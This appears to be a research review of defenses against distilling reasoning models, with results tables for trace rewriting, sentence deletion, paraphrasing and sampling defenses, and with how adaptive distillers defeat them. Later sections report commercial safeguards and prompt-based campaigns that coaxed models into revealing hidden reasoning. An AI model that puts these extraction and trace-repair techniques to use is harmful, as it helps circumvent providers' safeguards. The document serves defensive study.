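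The simplest instruction to the assistant was to make the trace unhelpful for distillation. A better one came from an automated search, in which another language model proposed instructions and the assistant used each one to rewrite traces for 100 GSM8K questions. Three proxy students then trained on the rewritten traces, and the instruction's score was the average number of points they lost on 100 other questions. The winning instruction after five rounds, which didn't mention distillation, was to use "an esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon" that would confuse a non-specialist.

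The table shows how students fared with this instruction and with no trace at all.

| Benchmark and student | Original traces | Rewritten traces | Final answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 1B | 30.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3B | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| GSM8K, Qwen 1.5B | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| MATH, Llama 1B | 8.2% | 5.3% | 6.5% |
| MATH, Llama 3B | 15.4% | 8.2% | 6.8% |
| MATH, Qwen 1.5B | 44.2% | 13.7% | 10.4% |

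The Qwen student had the largest loss, 61.3 percentage points on GSM8K. In every row, the rewritten trace helped the student little more than no trace, and it helped the smallest student on MATH slightly less than no trace.

These drops probably overstate what a distiller would lose. Dao and colleagues measured the untrained 3-billion-parameter Llama model at 43.5% on GSM8K, though their test differed in some details. If the student started near that score, a result of 8.6% means that training removed most of the ability it already had. A distiller who tested the student would discard it and keep the untrained model. They would then lose only the 14 or so points that the original traces would have added, rather than the 49 points between the two trained students.

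Obscure wording alone doesn't seem to cause the damage. When Ma, Yeoh and colleagues asked the teacher to write in this style from the start, students scored within 3% of those trained on ordinary traces. The 7-billion-parameter teacher may have followed the instruction only superficially. An assistant that already has a complete solution can also omit or compress steps without risking the answer, and those may be the steps a student needs.

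The assistant's ability matters too. The 3-billion-parameter Llama student lost 49.1 points on GSM8K with the 120-billion-parameter assistant and 34.1 with a 20-billion-parameter one. It still lost 27.5 points when the teacher rewrote its own traces, so an owner may not need a second model. When gpt-oss-120b was both teacher and rewriter, the loss was 34.6 points.

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues also tried using a proxy student's gradients, as the sampling methods do, to replace words. They shifted each token's numerical representation to raise the proxy's loss, then substituted the nearest real token. This hurt students less than the written instructions did. Swapping 30 individually chosen tokens per trace had a limited effect.

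Ding and colleagues' *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) introduces a gentler kind of rewriting called PART. It removes self-talk, such as "wait, let me check that", and moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the steps that lead to it. "12 × 10 is 120 and 12 × 5 is 60, so 12 × 15 is 180" would become "12 × 15 is 180, because 12 × 10 is 120 and 12 × 5 is 60". A person can follow either version, but a language model learns to predict text from left to right, so the second version trains it to state the result before working it out. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues say PART preserves meaning better than antidistillation sampling or DOGe but has a limited effect on students.

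### Deleting the sentences that steer the reasoning

A distiller can discard altered traces if it can spot them, so Hartman and colleagues looked for a few small edits that would cause most of the harm to distillation. Their method, TARS, deletes influential sentences, which they call "thought anchors".

TARS finds the sentences to delete using the teacher's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words the model draws on as it writes. Most heads spread their attention widely, but a few concentrate on the same few sentences. TARS picks the 32 heads that do this most, then scores each sentence by how much attention it gets through them from sentences well after it. Keyword rules sort the sentences by function. TARS deletes expressions of doubt first, then plans, then self-checks, starting with the highest-scoring sentences in each group. It always keeps the problem statement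 and the final answer.

This leaves most of the calculations in place and removes the sentences that explain why the model chose them. Ye and colleagues found that students learn more from self-checking solutions than from bare steps, which suggests that such sentences are worth removing. Hartman and colleagues also checked whether a student picks up the teacher's anchors. The rank correlation between the two models' sentence scores rose from 0.70 to 0.78 after distillation on MATH traces. Most of the agreement existed before distillation, so only a little of it can have come from the teacher.

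Students generally lost more accuracy as the number of deletions rose, on GSM8K, MATH and a harder mathematics set called DeepMath. Deleting random sentences had much less effect than deleting selected ones. But none of the three students tested on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, lost any accuracy, and neither did the smallest Llama student on MATH. On MATH, a Gemma student scored 11.9% after training on traces with up to ten deletions and 7.9% after training on the output of antidistillation sampling, but the sampling method also degraded the teacher far more.

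Ten deletions removed about 280 tokens, a fifth of the average trace, which is hardly a small edit. Hartman and colleagues prove a limit on how detectable such deletions are. If each token depends only on the previous $m$ tokens and every possible token has a probability of at least $\gamma$, then $k$ random deletions shift the distribution by at most

$$k\,m \log(1/\gamma)$$

nats, compared with ordinary text of the same length. The useful part of this result is that detectability grows no faster than in proportion to the number of deletions. The limit itself is too loose to reassure anyone. With $k = 10$, $m = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.001$, it is about 6,900 nats, while a few nats are enough to make two distributions easy to tell apart. When the choice of deletions depends on the prompt, the limit is higher still.

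*Protecting the Trace* (2026), presented at ICML, describes TraceGuard, which also targets the sentences in a completed trace that are most important to the teacher's reasoning. Like TARS, it doesn't require retraining the teacher or using a proxy student. The two methods are so similar that TraceGuard adds little independent evidence that such edits work.

### Nine simple defenses compared

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested defenses that a company could add to almost any service. In some settings, a separate model paraphrased the teacher's responses with increasing freedom. In others, the teacher replaced a fraction of its responses with plausible wrong ones. Still others removed the reasoning or cut off long responses. The teacher was Qwen3-14B. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on responses to 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general conversation.

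The table shows the student's scores on 500 MATH problems, the 164 HumanEval+ programming tasks, and MT-Bench, in which another model rates conversations from 1 to 10.

| Defense | MATH | HumanEval+ | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 |
| Light paraphrasing | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 |
| Moderate paraphrasing | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 |
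| 5% wrong responses | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 |
| 15% wrong responses | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 |
| 30% wrong responses | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 |
| Cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 |
| Cut off at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 |

Removing the reasoning was the only change that clearly hurt mathematics. The standard error of a single score is about 2 points on both MATH and HumanEval+, so most of the other differences could be due to chance, including the apparent benefit of heavy paraphrasing. Wrong responses steadily lowered the conversation rating but not the mathematics score. The mathematics result fits the s1 student's gains from training on traces of which nearly half were wrong.

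Removing the reasoning didn't hurt the student's programming performance, probably because a working program already contains the method. After the defense strips the explanation, a program still shows every step the computer will perform, whereas a mathematics solution is reduced to an answer such as "42".

### Why paraphrasing failed where rewriting worked

Jiang cautions that the teacher and student both came from the Qwen family, which may make distillation easier and harder to block. The student was also already capable. Neither explanation fits the rewriting results well. The student that lost 61.3 points was a Qwen model learning from a Qwen-based teacher. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues also found losses in two stronger students, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

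A more likely reason is that the two kinds of edit had different aims. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues selected their rewriting instructions for the harm they did to students. Jiang's instructions were not selected this way, and the paraphraser could reorganize a response freely as long as it stayed correct. Jiang's paraphraser was also a copy of the student's starting model. *Hint Tuning* found that students can learn more from their own style of reasoning than from a stronger model's, so these paraphrases may have made the material easier to learn.

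The students' training differed as well. Jiang used a lower learning rate and changed fewer of the student's parameters, and only 30% of the prompts were mathematical. Bad traces therefore had less chance to overwrite what the student already knew. This can't explain everything, because the same training more than halved the student's mathematics score when the reasoning was missing.

*DistillGuard* also gives no scores for the untrained student, so it's hard to tell how much distillation had improved it. If Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could already solve nearly 68% of the MATH problems, there was almost no gain for paraphrasing to remove. Jiang reports that removing the reasoning left the student substantially worse at mathematics than it had been before training. As with the heavily rewritten traces, a distiller could avoid this drop below the starting level by keeping the original model.

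The programming result may be the most relevant to a test of hacking ability. Transcripts from such a test contain many commands and scripts, which an owner can't rewrite without misrepresenting what the model did. If students learn from commands as they seem to learn from programs, editing the reasoning between the commands would leave much of the useful material intact. But HumanEval+ tasks require only a single function, and the student solved more than 90% of them when the teacher had no defense. None of these studies trained a student on an agent's transcripts.

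## Repeat tests against distillers who adapt

In the tests described so far, students trained on everything the defended teacher wrote, however strange. Jiang compared nine defenses under this assumption and calls the results upper bounds on protection, because a distiller could check answers, discard bad ones or work out which defense was running. Several groups have since tested language-model defenses against distillers who adapt in these ways. They mainly tested antidistillation sampling, which favors tokens that would harm a proxy student.

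### Describing the distiller

Libon and colleagues argue that judging whether a defense works requires first specifying what the distiller can do. Their framework adds an interface profile to the query budget $Q$ (requests) and the data budget $D$ (distinct prompts). The profile covers what the distiller can send besides the prompt, such as sampling settings or the opening words of the model's answer. It also covers what the provider does to the output before releasing it, and what the provider returns besides text, such as token probabilities.

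The teacher's owner has some control over all of these, but not over what the distiller does afterwards on its own computers. The framework therefore doesn't count the effort the distiller spends on cleaning, selection and training.

The two budgets differ because writing a good new prompt takes effort, while repeating an old one takes only another request. The original test of antidistillation sampling set both to about 5,200, with one request per question. An evaluation with ten attempts at each task has $Q = 10D$, a higher ratio than any that Libon and colleagues tested. The evaluator also learns which attempts passed. The owner and the evaluator can at least agree on a narrow interface beforehand.

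### Cleaning the traces and repeating the queries

Libon and colleagues ran their own test with the same teacher, proxy, student and GSM8K questions as the original experiment. They tried the defense at five strengths, all of which kept the teacher's accuracy at 70% or higher, compared with about 90% without the defense. At the strong end of this range, a student trained on the raw traces did worse than it had before training.

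Deleting repeated passages from the traces lifted the student above its untrained level at all five perturbation strengths. It required no extra requests and no knowledge of the defense. The traces show that deletion helped so much because the perturbation often pushes the teacher into repeating nonsense until it reaches the length limit. In one example, the teacher correctly worked out how many minutes a man spends on his dog, then filled line after line with the same emoticon. Deleting the repetition left a sound solution with one stray word.

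Other kinds of cleaning had mixed results. When a commercial language model also deleted tokens that looked like noise, the student lost only about as much accuracy as the teacher, so the extra harm to the student disappeared. Discarding traces with wrong answers helped only slightly, which fits the earlier evidence that students also learn from incorrect traces. Deleting tokens to which the student assigned low probability made the results worse.

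Repeating queries helped only when the distiller had more requests than prompts. With $Q = D$, a distiller who repeated questions the teacher had got wrong had to skip others, and the student scored about the same. Student accuracy rose steadily with larger query budgets. At the three mildest strengths, twice as many requests as prompts made the student almost as accurate as one trained on ordinary samples.

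Why twice as many, and not three times or ten? Libon and colleagues propose an answer that they call the matched-utility budget. An honest user who needs a correct answer also has to ask again when the defended teacher gets it wrong, and the distiller should get at least as many tries. If the teacher answers question $x$ correctly with probability $p_x$, and the tries are independent, an honest user needs $1/p_x$ tries on average. The budget is therefore

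$$Q = \sum_x \frac{1}{p_x}.$$

Suppose the teacher always solves half of the questions and solves the other half 40% of the time. Its accuracy is 70%, and an honest user needs one try on the easy questions and 2.5 on the hard ones, or 1.75 on average. At that rate, a distiller with 5,231 prompts would get about 9,150 requests. A stronger perturbation makes the teacher wrong more often, so the distiller would get more requests.

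At the stronger settings in the tested range, this budget brought students nearly level with those trained on ordinary samples. Libon and colleagues interpolated that result from nearby budgets instead of training students at this one. They also estimated the number of tries using only the questions that the teacher solved within 16 attempts (over 90% of them), so the true budget would be larger. Extra requests stopped helping only at a far stronger setting, where the teacher rarely wrote a usable trace.

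The matched-utility argument depends on honest users recognizing a wrong answer and paying to ask again, but many customers can't tell when an answer is wrong. An evaluator can, but it has no reason to retry until the model succeeds, because a failure is a valid result. It usually repeats every task to reduce noise in the score, though, so it may still reach a similar budget.

Libon and colleagues also let the distiller choose the first token of each answer. This raised student accuracy by about 5 more points at every query budget and, at the larger budgets, brought students close to full recovery at all five defense strengths. The defense most often changes the teacher's preferred token where the teacher is uncertain, and a conventional opening word makes the teacher more certain about what comes next. An owner can block this method by not letting outsiders start the answer.

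### Giving more weight to useful traces

Allouah and colleagues tested the adaptive student from their distillation game. This student adapts only by giving more weight to the traces that seem most useful, and it needs a small set of trustworthy solutions to judge that. It makes no extra requests and doesn't edit the traces.

At each training step, the student calculates the gradient-based value $v$ of every trace in the current batch and gives the trace a weight proportional to $e^{\eta v}$, as in the theory. The experiments use $\eta = 0.5$, so two traces with values of 2 and −2 get 88% and 12% of their combined weight. The student recalculates the values as it learns, so the method doesn't assume, as the theory does, that a trace's value is fixed.

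The table compares this student with a passive one on the same traces, averaged over three training runs.

| Benchmark and sampling method | Passive student | Reweighting student |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, ordinary | 57% | 57% |
| GSM8K, antidistillation | 34% | 52% |
| GSM8K, product of experts | 39% | 49% |
| MATH, ordinary | 15% | 15% |
| MATH, antidistillation | 9% | 13% |
| MATH, product of experts | 9% | 13% |

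Reweighting gave no benefit on ordinary traces, so it isn't a better way to train in general. On GSM8K, it cut the damage from antidistillation sampling from 23 points to 5, about as much as the teacher itself lost from the defense. Against product-of-experts sampling, which mixes the teacher's predictions with a proxy's, the damage fell from 18 points to 7, and the teacher lost about 6. On MATH, about 2 points of damage remained, which is hard to distinguish from noise.

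The ranking of the two defenses also changed. Antidistillation sampling looked clearly stronger against the passive student but lost that advantage against the adaptive one, even though it takes much longer to run.

Simple filters helped much less. When Allouah and colleagues discarded traces with long repetitions or characters from an unexpected script, passive students gained 2.6 points against antidistillation sampling and 5.5 against product-of-experts sampling. Students trained on reweighted, unfiltered traces scored 15.7 and 12.7 points higher than those filtered students, respectively. Discarding a whole trace also loses any sound reasoning before the nonsense, which may be why deleting only the repeated passages worked so well for Libon and colleagues.

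These figures are a lower bound on leakage, because a distiller who can do more than reweight should do at least as well. Some distillers may not match them, though. Trustworthy solutions are easy to find for school mathematics, but a distiller working from hacking transcripts would need its own examples of good work, which a serious AI developer would probably have.

### Filters against other defenses

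Dao and colleagues tested a filter against their own defense, CALA, which trains a small adapter to alter the teacher's logits. The distiller runs the untrained student on each trace and calculates the trace's perplexity,

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t)\Big),$$

where $p(y_t)$ is the probability that the student gives to token $t$ of $T$. A high value means that the text surprises the student. The distiller then discards the 20% of traces with the highest perplexity. The table shows student accuracy on GSM8K from single runs.

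| Teacher accuracy | CALA, unfiltered → filtered | Antidistillation sampling, unfiltered → filtered |
|---|---|---|
| about 90% | 55.5% → 56.4% | 61.0% → 59.6% |
| about 84% | 50.8% → 54.0% | 55.7% → 56.7% |
| about 79% | 47.3% → 51.8% | 50.4% → 50.0% |
| about 65% | 34.2% → 44.6% | 38.6% → 41.3% |

Part of CALA's protection survived the filter. When the teacher scored about 79%, the student trained with the filter scored 51.8%, several points below the roughly 57% that students reached with ordinary traces. At the strongest setting, the filter brought the student back to about its untrained score of 43.5%, so the distiller gained almost nothing from the traces. That setting also lowered the teacher's accuracy by about a quarter.

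The filter did little against antidistillation sampling, even though that method produces less fluent text. Perhaps the damage is spread over most of the traces, so discarding a fifth of them doesn't help. The filter was also a mild test, since reweighting and deleting repetitions both did far more against antidistillation sampling. Nobody has tried either against CALA. Dao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test paraphrasing or distillers who verify the reasoning.

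Hartman and colleagues delete sentences with the aim of leaving filters nothing to find. This should help against a distiller who looks for odd text. It offers less protection against one who reweights the training data by usefulness, since reweighting doesn't depend on detecting the defense. However, reweighting can't restore a sentence that is missing from every trace.

The most important new evidence on trace rewriting comes from Allouah and colleagues, who examined the rewritten GSM8K training set that Ma, Yeoh and colleagues released. The median trace had shrunk from 240 words to 2, and 72% of the rewritten traces had five words or fewer. This explains why students trained on them did little better than students trained on bare answers. Such a defense is hard to undo because hardly anything remains to clean or reweight, but it also leaves an evaluator almost no reasoning to check.

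One test outside mathematics concerns a model's ability to grade other models' answers. In *JudgeStealer*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected scores from a teacher, converted them into comparisons and rankings, and trained a student on all three. The method chose each new batch of queries partly by how uncertain the student was about them. The student's best accuracy was 73.3% in scoring and 87.0% in choosing the better of two answers. They report that the method remained effective against an antidistillation perturbation. A grader's output may be a single number, and an owner can't change that number without changing the service itself.

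### Reinforcement learning after distillation

A distiller can skip repairing the traces if later training repairs the student. Javaheri and colleagues tested this by adding reinforcement learning after distillation.

In the main experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen student learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen teacher that used antidistillation sampling. Low, mild and high poisoning cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its normal value. A further experiment repeated the low and mild settings with a 3-billion-parameter Llama student and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen teacher. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests before and after reinforcement learning (RL).

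| Traces used for distillation | Qwen student, before RL → after | Llama student, before RL → after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% → 40.3% | 12.1% → 24.3% |
| Undefended | 38.0% → 40.6% | 18.5% → 27.9% |
| Low poisoning | 34.9% → 40.8% | 17.1% → 22.3% |
| Mild poisoning | 30.7% → 41.3% | 14.0% → 21.4% |
| High poisoning | 13.1% → 34.3% | not tested |

For the Qwen student, reinforcement learning erased the effect of low and mild poisoning. Only high poisoning caused a lasting loss, and at that level the teacher was nearly useless. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defense can look effective right after distillation but fail once the distiller finishes training.

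The first row of the table weakens that conclusion. The Qwen student reached 40.3% without distillation, so even undefended traces added only 0.3 points in the end. The experiment shows that moderate poisoning did no permanent harm to this student, but not that the distiller kept the benefit of the traces, because on average there was hardly any benefit to keep. The clearest sign of a benefit is on the contest problems of Minerva Math, where reinforcement learning alone gave 36.9% and students first trained on undefended, low-poisoning or mild-poisoning traces all reached about 39%.

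The Llama results suggest the opposite. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on undefended traces scored 3.6 points higher than the student that had skipped distillation, while both poisoned students scored lower than it. The low-poisoning student trailed the undefended one by 5.6 points, up from 1.4 before reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the poisoned students may just have had a worse teacher. That may be right, but an owner who only wants to prevent copying would still count the result as a success. An evaluator would not, because a 10% relative cut would lower a true score of 50% to 45%. Weaker settings would have distorted the score less, but they had no clear effect on the Llama student even before reinforcement learning.

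So the evidence that reinforcement learning defeats antidistillation sampling comes from one very small student, and a larger student from another family contradicts it.

### Why further training could repair a student

The explanation that Javaheri and colleagues offer starts from what each kind of training rewards. Let $p_t$ be the teacher's distribution over complete answers and $p_s$ the student's. Training on sampled answers reduces, on average,

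$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, p_s).$$

This divergence becomes very large if the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher often writes. The student therefore learns to cover all of the teacher's approaches, even if it carries out many of them badly.

Reinforcement learning gives a reward $r$ of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Developers often add a small bonus, $\beta$ times the entropy $H(p_s)$, to keep the student's answers varied. The student then maximizes

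$$\mathbb{E}_{p_s}[r] + \beta H(p_s) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_s \,\|\, p^*), \qquad p^* = \frac{e^{r/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $p^*$ is an ideal teacher that strongly favors correct answers and $Z$ makes its probabilities sum to 1. The student now comes first in the divergence, so it pays heavily for writing wrong answers but very little for ignoring some of the correct ones. It tends to settle on approaches that already work for it.

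Distillation and reinforcement learning complement each other because distillation widens the range of problems that a student can sometimes solve, and reinforcement learning can only reinforce successes that happen. If the student solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, 64 attempts will include at least one success about 73% of the time. If it solves the problem in 0.01% of its attempts, the chance is below 1%, and the student will probably learn nothing from that problem.

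By this account, poisoned traces do lasting harm only if they stop the student from ever solving the problems. A student that has learned the right approach but makes many mistakes can recover. However, Javaheri and colleagues measured this widening only in students of undefended teachers, so this explanation for the poisoned students' recovery is plausible but untested.

### Rebuilding traces from summaries

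A summary of the teacher's reasoning might be enough to train a student that needs only a rough guide to the teacher's approach. Javaheri and colleagues tested this with open models, whose full traces they could use for comparison. One model summarized the traces of a 14-billion-parameter teacher, describing each step in words and keeping the key results but not the full derivations. A weak 3-billion-parameter model then expanded the summaries into full-length solutions, and a Llama student of the same size trained on those solutions. The table shows the student's accuracy after reinforcement learning.

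| Traces used for distillation | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 17.3% | 14.8% |
| Full traces | 48.7% | 23.6% | 19.4% |
| Traces rebuilt from summaries | 36.7% | 22.5% | 21.0% |

On the two harder tests, the rebuilt traces worked about as well as the originals. On GSM8K, training on them gave worse results than no distillation, but a second round of distillation and reinforcement learning on harder questions raised the rebuilt-trace student to 49.0%, about level with the full-trace student's 48.4%. The full-trace student then led by 1.3 points across all three tests.

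Solutions that the weak model wrote without seeing the teacher's summaries gave the student no advantage after reinforcement learning, so the gain did come from the teacher. Training directly on the summaries gave no lasting advantage either. The student needed both the teacher's information and a worked-out solution.

This matters because an owner and an evaluator might compromise by having the evaluator receive only a summary of each transcript. A summary detailed enough to show how the model solved a task may also be detailed enough to train another model on. The tested summaries covered every step, though, and vaguer ones would presumably leak less.

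### How far the results generalize

All the students trained on mathematics had at most 3 billion parameters. A rival developer's stronger model might repair bad traces more easily, or it might have less to learn from them.

Nearly all of the evidence also comes from mathematics, where a distiller can check answers automatically and find trustworthy solutions. Capture-the-flag tasks have checkable answers too, so repeated queries and reinforcement learning could also work there. It is less clear whether cleaning would work on a transcript of commands and program output, and nobody has tested it.

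Most of these experiments targeted antidistillation sampling, which may be unusually easy to clean because the nonsense it produces is repetitive. CALA has been tested against one filter, and product-of-experts sampling against reweighting and simple filters. Neither has been tested against a student that continued training with reinforcement learning. A defense may look more robust than antidistillation sampling only because fewer people have tried to break it.

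The distillers in these tests were not especially strong either. Libon and colleagues say they weren't looking for the best possible attack, and no experiment combined cleaning, repeated queries, reweighting and reinforcement learning. But every test gave the distiller thousands of traces. Reweighting and filtering leave a student with fewer effective examples, which matters little with 5,000 traces but could matter a great deal with 40 or 400.

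### Raising the distiller's costs

The defenders' best reply is that even an imperfect defense makes copying more expensive, because cleaning traces takes work and repeated queries cost money. Ngo and Chattopadhyay make this case for their method, which adds a vector to the teacher's internal activations to change its style of reasoning. The teacher might digress into an irrelevant problem, follow a dead end before correcting itself, or write in dense jargon. The service chooses a style separately for each request from a suspected distiller, so repeating a query doesn't reveal a stable pattern.

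They would rather deceive a distiller than ban it, because a banned distiller can open a new account, while a deceived one keeps paying for data and finds out how little it is worth only after training a student. This argument has some force against a commercial campaign of 100 million exchanges, since having to double the number of requests would double the bill and give the provider more chances to notice. It has less force against someone who needs only 1,000 traces. A serious developer would pay for expensive reinforcement learning anyway, and Javaheri and colleagues expect rebuilding traces from summaries to cost little by comparison.

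Libon and colleagues add that a defense can do harm if its owner overestimates it. An owner who believed the original results for antidistillation sampling might release traces it would otherwise keep private.

In an evaluation between rivals, the owner can't hide the perturbation, because the evaluator has to approve the software in the enclave. The owner has one advantage over a commercial provider, since the two sides fix the number of attempts in advance and a rival that receives 400 transcripts can't buy more. But 400 transcripts are few enough for skilled people to repair by hand.

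## Observations of deployed commercial systems

Companies that sell access to language models already change some of what their customers receive, partly to hinder distillation. Their published results are mostly about how much material distillers collect, and much less about what student models learn from it.

### Which measures change the outputs

In February 2026, Anthropic listed four kinds of defense against distillation. Three find distillers or shut them out: detecting suspicious traffic, sharing information with other companies, and verifying customers more strictly. The fourth, then in development, was a set of safeguards to make outputs less useful for distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes a similar mix of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. Banning accounts may work well, but it doesn't change the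 outputs, so its success isn't evidence that perturbation works.

Commercial systems most often change their outputs by summarizing the reasoning. The model writes a full trace, but the customer sees only a summary of it written by a model. Libon and colleagues report that OpenAI does this for its o-series models and Anthropic for Claude 4. They note that providers also summarize to reduce delays, not only to prevent distillation. Summarizing can't change a score that depends only on answers, because the model still uses the full trace to answer.

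Many providers have also stopped returning token probabilities because of the risk of extraction. This denies distillers the most informative training data, but also rules out tests that grade a model by the probability it gives to each possible answer.

Distillers have responded by trying to recover the hidden reasoning. Anthropic describes prompts from DeepSeek that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation that the company first observed in early July 2026. The operators manipulated exchanges with the model so that it would reproduce reasoning meant to stay hidden. They didn't break OpenAI's encryption or reach stored conversations.

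Much of the recent work therefore goes into keeping the original traces hidden. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes two of OpenAI's measures. Classifiers check whether the model has copied its reasoning into the instructions it sends to outside tools. The service also ties each piece of reasoning to the preceding messages. If a customer edits an earlier message, the service drops the reasoning that followed, so the customer can't reframe the conversation and ask the model to spell out its earlier reasoning.

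Anthropic has a similar feature called preserved thinking. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许), a Chinese news account of the company's October announcement, reports that API accounts created after August 31, 2026 can't edit the conversation history of Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5. Older models also can't read the reasoning of newer ones.

These restrictions could affect evaluation results even though they don't edit the answers themselves. Programs that run agents through long tasks often shorten or rewrite earlier messages to save space. If that makes the service discard the model's reasoning, the model has to continue without it and may do worse. Two evaluators could also get different results from the same program because one has an older account.

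### Invented tools in Claude Code

The clearest reported case of deliberate poisoning in a commercial product comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose source code leaked in March 2026. Libon and colleagues, citing an analysis of the leak, describe two defenses against distillation in the code. One summarizes the model's reasoning between tool uses. The other has Anthropic's service insert fake tool definitions into the hidden instructions at the start of a session.

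A tool definition describes what a tool does and how to call it, and the invented definitions describe tools that don't exist. They are probably meant to contaminate the records of a distiller who collects sessions in bulk, so that the student model learns about a set of tools that no real system has. Because the definitions change the model's input, their effect on its output is indirect and hard to predict. The model might ignore the extra tools, mention them, or try to use one.

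A benchmark run through Claude Code could have included the same invented definitions. The model receives them before it acts, unlike a summary, so they could change its choices and its score. Nobody has published a measurement of that effect or of the harm to a student model, and the leaked code doesn't show how many sessions the defense reached.

### What the companies' figures count

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports "early evidence" that the company's new methods cut the data harvested by distillers by about 90% to 99%. According to a Reuters report, carried by Deccan Chronicle as *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the figure refers to the reasoning tokens that distillers extracted. Anthropic measured it on its own traffic, so it can include only extraction that the company could detect or estimate.

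It also combines several measures. According to 许, Anthropic restricted access to reasoning, added a two-stage classifier to stop extraction attempts, and made repeated attempts more expensive. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. The total can't show how much each measure contributed, and none of them makes an extracted trace harder to learn from.

OpenAI's main figure is the success rate of attempts to extract reasoning that the model wrote in response to earlier prompts. O'Shei reports that it fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra on an internal test. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report, says these are averages. An average can hide one attack method that still works well, and a distiller would soon settle on that method.

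DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a machine-written brief, separately reports that the success rate for extracting reasoning about the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. It says the results come from tests with six attacking models.

These rates are per attempt, and a distiller can retry. At a 54.0% success rate, collecting 1,000 traces takes about 1,850 attempts. At 0.2%, it takes about 500,000, still far below the millions of exchanges in the reported campaigns. The provider would probably ban many of the accounts before the distiller finished, so the low success rate and the bans reinforce each other.

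### Why less data need not mean less learning

Anthropic's description of its October post treats the drop in collected data as a fall of more than 90% in "the rate of distillation", but a student can lose 90% of its data without losing 90% of its gains. The student in *s1* learned almost as much from 1,000 selected traces as from all 59,000. A distiller that has lost most of its data can keep the most useful traces and use its remaining requests to target skills its student lacks. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, also says that a developer can target specific skills through its choice of prompts as well as their number.

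Training on fewer tokens does seem to make students somewhat less accurate. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two teachers and had other models compress them to between 9% and 21% of their original length. Students trained on the uncompressed traces were the most accurate. But that experiment shortened every trace, while a distiller with fewer tokens can choose which full traces to keep.

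A student model's abilities also depend on the rest of its training. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the computing power available to train the student as a second influence, alongside the number of outputs. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nathan Lambert points out that modern training has many stages, which make it hard to tell how much of a finished model's ability came from the model it learned from. For example, a distiller might use a commercial model to produce its first batch of data, then train a small specialized model to produce more.

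Distillers can also switch models. Anthropic reports that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. According to 许, Anthropic warns that distillers may move to less protected models from other developers. In that case, a fall in Anthropic's own figures would partly reflect distillers getting their data elsewhere.

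The most informative company result therefore compares two student models. 许 reports that Anthropic trained one on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and the other on summaries of that reasoning. The first scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software problems, and the second scored 71.8%. The 8.6-point gap is too large to be sampling noise.

The share of the training gain that summarizing removed depends on the student's score before training. If the student started at 60%, training on full reasoning added 20.4 points and training on summaries added 11.8, so summarizing removed about two-fifths of the gain. If it started at 70%, summarizing removed more than four-fifths. In either case, the student trained on summaries could still solve most of the problems.

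OpenAI ran a similar comparison on programming and defensive security tasks, which are closer to a hacking test. According to O'Shei, students trained on exact traces did better than those trained on summaries, and the advantage remained after a small amount of reinforcement learning. This is less favorable to the distiller than the laboratory result in which traces rebuilt from summaries worked about as well as the originals on harder mathematics. But OpenAI used high-level summaries, which may have contained less of the method, and nobody appears to have expanded them into full solutions before training.

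### Distillers who check for poisoning

Summaries are a visible change, but hidden poisoning works only while the distiller fails to notice it. The NSA, CISA and FBI say the accused Chinese companies run quality checks meant to detect such countermeasures. The agencies make this claim in a single phrase in their advisory's summary and don't specify there which companies run the checks or what the checks have caught. China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory's allegations on September 9 as lacking factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

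The claim is plausible even without more detail, because these distillers have another reason to check what they receive. The agencies say the companies buy access through a gray market of resellers, and a reseller could pass off a cheaper model as an expensive one. Checks for that fraud would also catch clumsy poisoning.

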